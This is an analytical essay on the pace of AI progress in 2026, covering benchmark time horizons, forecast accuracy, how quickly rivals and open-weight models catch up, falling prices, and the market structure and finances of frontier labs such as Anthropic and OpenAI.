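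Comparing models with people is also becoming a less useful way to measure progress. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Much of the remaining work can't be scored by a program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

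Models are improving at this kind of work. METR rated the best recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two verbal grades a year apart can't show whether progress is speeding up. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The evidence of acceleration will therefore keep coming mainly from work that can be checked.

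### How the forecasts turned out

Another way to judge the pace is to compare it with what people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

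Todd also underestimated how fast models would improve. In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra compute at answer time and better software for agents would all keep producing gains until 2028. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Forecasters who assumed too slow a rate of progress in early 2025 would have fallen further behind each month even if the true rate had never changed, so their underestimates don't show that progress accelerated. FrontierMath is also the kind of test likely to produce the largest surprises, because its answers are easy to check. But Todd's results reach beyond mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed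 $100 billion in July. Customers don't pay that much for higher test scores alone. These results are hard to reconcile with a slowdown in 2025 or 2026.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence against the benchmarks comes from the labs' daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) took figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) on how agents perform on real tasks inside the two companies. He compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time with what the popular charts imply. For the charts, he used the *AI 2027* curve and horizons that people extrapolate from ECI scores, not METR's measured horizons.

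| Prediction at 80% success | Compared with real tasks at OpenAI | Compared with real tasks at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon extrapolated from the ECI score of the matching model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| Horizon extrapolated for the best model on 1 September | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The extrapolated horizon for 1 September was 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 for OpenAI gives a real horizon of about 12 minutes, and dividing it by 177 for Google gives about 9 minutes. Naam concludes that the charts badly mislead people about present abilities and future growth.

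However, much of this gap is between the extrapolations and METR's own measurements. A day before Naam's post, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours at 50% success. Horizons at 80% success are shorter, by a factor of about 5 for GPT-5 and about 14 for Opus 4.6. If the factor for the newest models is in that range, their measured 80% horizon would be two to five hours, which is 10 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times.

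A comparison at 50% success gives a similar result. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of somewhat less than three hours in real work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. At METR's rate of doubling, models need about a year to close this gap, so a forecast for real work based on benchmark horizons would be about a year early if the gap stays the same.

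It also explains how OpenAI's statements can be consistent. In September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent may well complete some tasks of that length and still fail half of those that take three hours. Real tasks have unclear instructions and no automatic check, and a system that completes a famous proof can still fail at an easy question.

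Naam's critics objected that the ECI may be the wrong measure to extrapolate from, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to about 5, but the 50% horizon only from 2 hours 17 minutes to about an hour and a half. Figures at 50% success are therefore a safer basis for comparing benchmarks with real work.

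Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts predict. Impossible tasks don't explain this as easily, because if their share stays the same, they shorten every horizon by about the same factor and don't change the growth rate. A change in what people delegate is a better explanation. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, and a three-hour task delegated in October may be harder than one delegated in June. But the real horizon would also grow more slowly if recent gains were concentrated in tasks that a program can check. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

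## How quickly competitors match an advance

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also puts R1's lag at 130 days. Raschka measures lag from the first day a closed model, one that people can use only through its developer, scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek probably also needed less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1's, very speculatively, at ten times that.

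Other labs soon had reasoning models too. o1 scores 142.7 on the ECI, and Epoch AI gives these dates and scores for some of the models that followed:

| Date | Model | Company | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI | 141.6 |
| 19 February 2025 | Grok-3 mini (score for the April version) | xAI | 141.2 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 142.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 |
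| 28 May 2025 | R1, updated version | DeepSeek | 142.2 |
| 17 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | Google | 146.7 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 145.6 |

Anthropic matched o1 less than six months after the preview, since the difference of 0.7 points is well inside the margin of error. o3 then opened a gap of about five points, which xAI closed with Grok 4 84 days after customers could first use o3. OpenAI had already shown o3 in December 2024, more than six months before Grok 4, so the lead looks shorter when counted from o3's release.

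Reasoning models were a breakthrough, and rivals still matched them within months. Short leads are therefore poor evidence that advances have become small, since large advances can also be easy to copy.

### How an advance reaches rivals

Rivals learned from o1's release alone that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one runner has done it, others know it is possible and try harder. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with limited public information. DeepSeek's R1 paper was much more useful to imitators because it described the method step by step. But the frontier labs could also read it, and they had more compute for applying the method.

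Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French company with far less compute. But people move in the other direction too, and the richest labs can outbid everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff moves probably help all labs copy advances faster, without favouring those that are behind.

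An open-weight release gives rivals a finished model that they can run, study and train further. After DeepSeek released R1, several other Chinese companies released their models' weights, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. A company that downloads such a model can use its abilities immediately but still has to work out how to build a better one.

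The remaining channel is distillation, in which a competitor sends a frontier model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the 4 billion or so that were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to other models. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on R1's answers, close to R1's own 79.8%. The smallest model trained on those answers, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%.

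Distillation can save a lot of compute, but how much depends on the test. Epoch AI's comparison shows a several-fold saving on GPQA Diamond and a saving of several hundred-fold or more on an easier mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that a lab could save several-fold across a broad range of abilities. The student model still needs its own reinforcement learning to work well in many environments. A frontier lab can also prevent distillation of its best model by not releasing it.

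Epoch AI doubts that all these channels together can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. Even a lab that knew exactly how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently has not spared them most of the research.

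### Company secrets and compute

If rivals can learn most methods within months, better methods should give a company little lasting advantage. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and calculated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Then they fitted an equation:

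ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

The period term is the same for every model released in the same span of months, so it measures methods that the whole field shares. The company term measures what one developer's models have in common after allowing for compute and date, and this is the "secret sauce". The model term is whatever remains. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left side, so an effect of any size converts into compute:

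equivalent increase in compute = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

Shared methods improved by 0.69 over the period, equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The company effects range much more widely. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain why the best score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, and why progressively smaller models from major developers could score at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 needed about 50 times as much compute to reach that level as Nvidia's later Minitron 4B.

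| Source of change, in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the contribution from compute is larger than the total gain. For small, cheap models, shared methods and company-specific methods are each worth roughly as much as a tenfold increase in compute. A company's own methods therefore help it most in making existing abilities cheaper.

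The frontier result depends on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not disclosed it, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 40 times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and the odd penalty of 1.3 for the individual model would shrink to 0.5. Scale would still be the largest factor, as it was when the researchers left out all the models whose compute estimates came from the same source.

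The company effects are also uncertain. Those for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are about as large as their standard errors, so the data can't show that these labs used compute better than small developers did. The company effect also includes anything that raises scores on this particular test, such as training on similar questions. Efficiency varies within companies as well. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for company and date. A company that could reliably apply secret methods would get more consistent results, unless many of its models had other purposes.

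The study and Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years cover different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, and when they added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Their equation also assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, so if a method helps more at larger scales, they attribute the extra gain to compute. Their finding is good evidence that rivals without much compute fell behind before 2025, but weak evidence about how much the methods of 2026 contribute.

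### Gaps between the leading labs

Google took the lead on the ECI on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 153.7 after 23 days, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 155.3 after 79 days and Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 after 141 days. GPT-5.2's 0.2-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is far too small to mean anything, but the later two scores are high enough to show that Anthropic and Meta had roughly caught up. By late April 2026 the best public models of all four companies scored between 155.1 and 159.4.

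The labs stayed close together after that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. By 17 July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of it on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from about ten benchmarks. In late October Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on a new version of the index. Anthropic led again by 3 December, at least on the separate Progress Index that Raschka used, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. As of that day, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That range implies that the top closed models were only about a point apart.

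These comparisons cover only public models. Labs sometimes withhold their best models for months, so the real gaps between labs could be larger or smaller.

### Gaps between closed and open-weight models

Researchers have more often measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, partly because this lag shows how long a dangerous ability stays under a developer's control. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged three months, or about 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from January 2023 to October 2025. From January to May 2026, it averaged four months, or 8 points.

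The four-month estimate is lenient. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated samples, to allow for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Eight points also separate GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Government testers have studied GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old at the time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it was four months behind closed models on short cybersecurity tasks and seven months behind on simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one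 32-step attack, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but if the difference holds up, short tests understate how far open-weight models are behind closed ones on long tasks.

Several smaller measurements cover the rest of the year. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, reports a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks.

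| Date | Test | Lag in months | Lag in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 | 7 |
| January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 to 6 | 8 |
| June 2026 | CAISI's overall assessment | 6 | |
| June 2026 | AISI's cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 | |
| 1 September 2026 | ECI | | 5 |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 | |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 | |
| 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 | 31 |

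Measuring the lag on a single date can be misleading because it grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although its score and the model it had matched stayed the same. The choice of date may also explain a disagreement about the longer trend. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. Both can be right because R1 came out after the December measurement and before the end of January.

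The measured lag depends as much on the test as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with secret questions and four to six months behind on public ones, possibly because their developers train more for the public tests. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. K3.1 Pro's gap in December was 11 to 12 points, but it can't be compared with July's because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between so that most of it uses private data.

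Open-weight developers have kept pace with the frontier but have not caught up. The gap on public tests narrowed a little between spring and autumn 2026, from 8 ECI points to 5, but the lag in months showed no clear trend. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, but Barry's figure for October gives no sign of further narrowing. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and got a lag of 4.4 months, with horizons doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 for closed ones. At those rates open-weight models would eventually catch up, but METR has since put the doubling time for the best public models at 3.6 months, which would remove the open-weight models' advantage in growth rate.

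### Why a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

When rivals match a model, its developer has to lower the price or offer something better. Prices also fall because chips improve and better methods need less computation. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes in price data up to November 2025. Anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, shrinking profit margins are a likely reason. The team then removed the effect of cheaper hardware and attributed the remaining fall in prices to efficiency.

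| Yearly fall in price for a given score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Efficiency | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| All causes multiplied | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Efficiency was the largest cause on both tests. Competition mattered little on the science questions but explains more than a third of the fall on the mathematics test, measured on a logarithmic scale. These shares are approximate, since the 90% confidence interval for efficiency on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8. The hardware figure is also slightly too high if performance per dollar grows by the 30% a year given in its source. Correcting it to 1.3 would raise efficiency to about 3.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same efficiency estimate of 3.2 and notes that it is close to the rate at which pretraining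 becomes more efficient.

Copying probably also explains part of the efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues include distillation in this category, and a small model trained to imitate a large one can give similar answers at a much lower cost. Copying therefore lowers prices by cutting margins and by making models cheaper to run. But buyers get these savings only if they keep switching to the models with the best score for their price. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by only about 1.2 times a year.

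More recent price data compare individual models and don't give a yearly rate. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, compared with $2.75 for the slightly better Claude Fable 5. AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, released four months later. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later. AISI used advertised prices, and some of the difference may come from companies accepting lower margins to win customers.

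### What a short lead is worth

How long a lead lasts determines how much a lab can afford to spend on getting it. In an invented example, a lab spends $1.5 billion on research and produces a better model, which earns it $500 million a month in extra profit until a rival catches up:

value of the lead = extra profit per month × months until rivals match it

If the lead lasts three months, it earns $1.5 billion, just enough to cover the cost of the research. If rivals catch up in six weeks, it earns $750 million, half that cost. At the same hypothetical rate, the 23-day gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 would have been worth about $380 million, and the 130-day gap between o1's preview and R1 about $2.1 billion.

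Fast copying therefore gives labs a reason to prefer cheap improvements to expensive ones, even if the expensive ones would bring larger advances. For this reason alone, a field could drift towards incremental work while it still had big ideas to pursue. But this calculation understates the value of a lead, because a lab can use a new model in its own research before anyone else sees it, and some customers stay after a rival has caught up.

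A rival also has to match the work customers pay for, which can take longer than matching test scores. R1 rivalled o1 on tests at about a thirtieth of the cost, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 different because these models can do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue by August 2026. By then Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. Token counts are a poor measure of profit, since a token from an open model is usually much cheaper, but they suggest that customers now switch to open-weight models for real work, which they hardly did when R1 came out.

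## What progress costs and how many companies can pay

A lab can pay for better answers in advance, through research and training, or when a customer asks a question. Pretraining and the research behind it are fixed costs, the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million, so the lab with the most customers pays the least per customer. Search at answer time is a cost per question that rises with the number of attempts. A customer can buy ten thousand attempts at an unsolved mathematics problem but needs only one for a recipe.

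Reinforcement learning lies between the two. The training is a fixed cost, but it requires realistic problems and a way to check the results, and it helps most with the kind of work those problems came from. A company that can see which code changes programmers keep, or that has years of settled insurance claims, owns data that a rival with more chips can't easily get. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe a similar structure in *Concentrating Intelligence*, with a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller one for adapting the model to each area of use, and a low cost of running it. They note that companies using AI often already own the data for such adaptation, such as a hospital's treatment records.

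Two hypothetical labs sell solutions to problems that a program can check. The large lab solves 10 billion problems a year and the small one solves 1 billion. Each attempt costs $0.40, and both labs retry a problem until an attempt passes the check, so the average running cost of a solution is $0.40 divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Lab | Research and training per year | Fixed cost per solution | Chance of success | Running cost per solution | Total |
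|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $10 billion | $1.00 | 80% | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Small lab, same research | $10 billion | $10.00 | 80% | $0.50 | $10.50 |
| Small lab, weaker model and more attempts | $1 billion | $1.00 | 20% | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on its own problems | $1.2 billion | $1.20 | 60% | $0.67 | $1.87 |

If the small lab matches the large lab's research, its solutions cost seven times as much as the large lab's. If it uses a weaker model and makes more attempts, they cost twice as much, and reinforcement learning reduces the gap to about 25%. But extra attempts help only when someone can check the answers, and the gain from reinforcement learning lasts only until the large lab has similar problems to train on.

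If demand grew tenfold, the large lab could spend $100 billion a year on research and still produce solutions for $1.50 each. Competition may force it to spend that much.

### Why a larger market may not have more firms

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton asked why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. If the cost of entry is fixed, such as the price of one factory, a larger market has room for more firms. But in some industries a firm can make its product more attractive by spending more on research or advertising. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because firms choose the amount as they compete, and sunk because a firm that leaves can't get the money back. A more attractive product earns more in a larger market, so the leading firms spend more and newcomers have to match them. The extra spending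 uses up revenue that could have supported additional firms.

A simple version of the model shows the difference. Let S be the total that buyers spend and N the number of equally good firms. In a standard model of competition, each firm earns S ÷ N² before fixed costs. If entry costs a set amount F, firms enter until S ÷ N² = F, which gives

N = √(S ÷ F)

A market four times as large then has twice as many firms. Now suppose that firms choose their quality, and that making a product 1% better takes β% more fixed spending. Each firm spends until the extra profit from slightly better quality equals its extra cost:

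2S(N − 1)² ÷ N³ = βF

New firms still enter until S ÷ N² = F. Substituting this for F removes S from the equation:

N + 1/N − 2 = β ÷ 2

The number of firms no longer depends on the size of the market. If β is 4.5, there are four firms. When the market grows from $100 billion to $400 billion, each firm's fixed spending rises from $6.25 billion to $25 billion, and there are still four firms. If the entry cost had stayed at $6.25 billion, the larger market would have eight.

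If progress were incremental in the sense that more research money bought only tiny improvements, β would be high, and Sutton's theory would predict more labs with smaller budgets. A β of 16.2, for example, gives ten firms, each spending a smaller share of the market's revenue. If spending still buys quality that customers notice, one would expect a few labs with rapidly growing budgets.

The theory requires that enough buyers pay for quality and that quality comes mainly from fixed spending. It fails if raising quality mostly raises the cost of each answer, because cheap and expensive products can then coexist. It also fails if buyers want such different things that research on one product does little for another, a case Sutton developed in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). Fast copying weakens the theory because rivals get some of the quality without the spending.

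### What the labs spend and earn

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its compute for those six months cost $8.9 billion. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The compute for serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, or at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

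Research costs far more than any single training run. If a chip completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Half of Anthropic's compute bill for the first six months of that year would pay for about 30 runs of that size. Few companies can afford the research needed to decide what to train, though many could afford one such run. In one week of July, AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

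Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed to 46%, from about 150% in the previous quarter, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48%. This included $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. Anthropic still had an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The adjusted figure leaves out employees' share-based pay, which probably explains much of the difference from the operating loss. Nearly all of the company's $80 billion net loss for the first half came from revaluing convertible notes, so it is a poor guide to how the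 business is doing.

OpenAI is further from profitability than Anthropic. Its reported results for 2025 were $13.1 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue that quarter at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. The figure for Anthropic's 2025 operating loss is from Almazora (2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), the growth rates in compute spending are from Josh You (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), and the figure for OpenAI's planned compute spending is from Epoch AI.

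| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, 2025 | More than $8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | Loss | Loss of $13.5 billion |
| Spending on compute | $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion committed for 2026 |
| Growth in compute spending | 4 times a year | 3 times a year |

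Google and Meta don't publish separate accounts for their AI labs. Both can pay for research with advertising revenue, so they don't need each model to earn back its cost quickly.

On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The Associated Press called it the biggest initial public offering ever. The new shareholders have limited control because a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

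In the same weeks, OpenAI was struggling to raise money. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November, Huxiu reports. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal forecast. OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year.

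### Testing the theory on AI

OpenAI's experience in the autumn is good evidence that buyers pay for quality. GPT-6 was popular when it came out in September, and third-quarter revenue rose by almost half. Customers disliked GPT-6.2, and growth stopped. Huxiu puts GPT-6.2's share of what developers spend on access to models through programming interfaces at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis's tests, so benchmarks evidently don't quite measure the quality that buyers pay for. One early tester found Astra almost unusable for really complex tasks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to work with.

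Sutton's second condition, that quality comes largely from fixed spending, holds for software and mathematics, where Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the progress remained at equal running cost. It holds less well for science questions, where only about half of the progress remained.

The number of leading labs has changed little as the market has grown. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). If the cost of entry had stayed fixed, a market 35 times larger would have about six times as many firms. But in November 2024 Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic at the top, with Meta not far behind. Epoch AI found that the same five companies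 had the most compute in late 2025. Anthropic's compute spending rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion.

Below the frontier, the market behaved as if entry had a set cost that fell over time. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier draft of the paper, Vipra and Korinek described a market in which GPT-4 was far ahead. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. So the theory explains why few labs stay at the frontier, while many can eventually reach any fixed level of quality.

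According to the theory, only a limited number of firms can lead, but the current leaders can still be displaced. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, had 69% of the market between them, and Anthropic was counted among the "others". Korinek and Vipra also point to xAI, which had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

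They also found in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which fits the theory less well. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut one another until prices cover only running costs. At such prices nobody can earn back the cost of research. That seems to have changed, since Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue in early 2026 was more than five times what it spent on compute to serve customers. Leads of a few months, customers' habits and differences in usability seem to be enough to keep prices well above running costs.

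The simple model also underestimates what labs spend. In that model, each of four firms would spend a quarter of its revenue on fixed costs. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fourfold in 2025, and in a market growing that fast, research that costs all of this year's revenue will cost only a quarter of next year's. OpenAI's 2025 costs were 2.6 times its 2025 revenue but only about 70% of its annualized revenue in November 2026. If a lab budgets for a market four times as large and its sales stay flat, it will make a very large loss, even if its models are still improving.

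Three years is a short test, and a shortage of chips could also have kept newcomers out. Labs may also spend for reasons outside the model, such as the hope that AI will soon do most of its own research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. But the main alternative, that extra spending no longer buys anything customers want, is hard to reconcile with how customers switched between models in 2026.

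### Chip makers and cloud companies

When labs compete by spending on research, much of the money goes to their suppliers. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft made up close to half of its costs in 2025 and exceeded its own revenue. One estimate put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98% in early 2024, while the labs that bought the chips were competing on price. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, recommends measuring concentration at each stage, since a competitive market for models can depend on a near-monopoly in one of its inputs. It also warns that concentration alone doesn't prove market power, because a firm may have won its customers by being more efficient.

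The suppliers also carry much of the risk. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Other companies own the buildings and chips, which they can finance because Anthropic has promised to pay. By November its commitments had reached $895.4 billion, not counting another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). The $895.4 billion equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, but Anthropic's customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

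If a large lab can't pay its fixed costs, its suppliers lose money. News of OpenAI's flat revenue set off a fall in Asian technology shares in December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised* (2026) notes that OpenAI is a major customer of Nvidia and Oracle. Some suppliers also own shares in the labs and could lose money on those too. Amazon, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, raised the value of its stake in the company by about $50.5 billion in one quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

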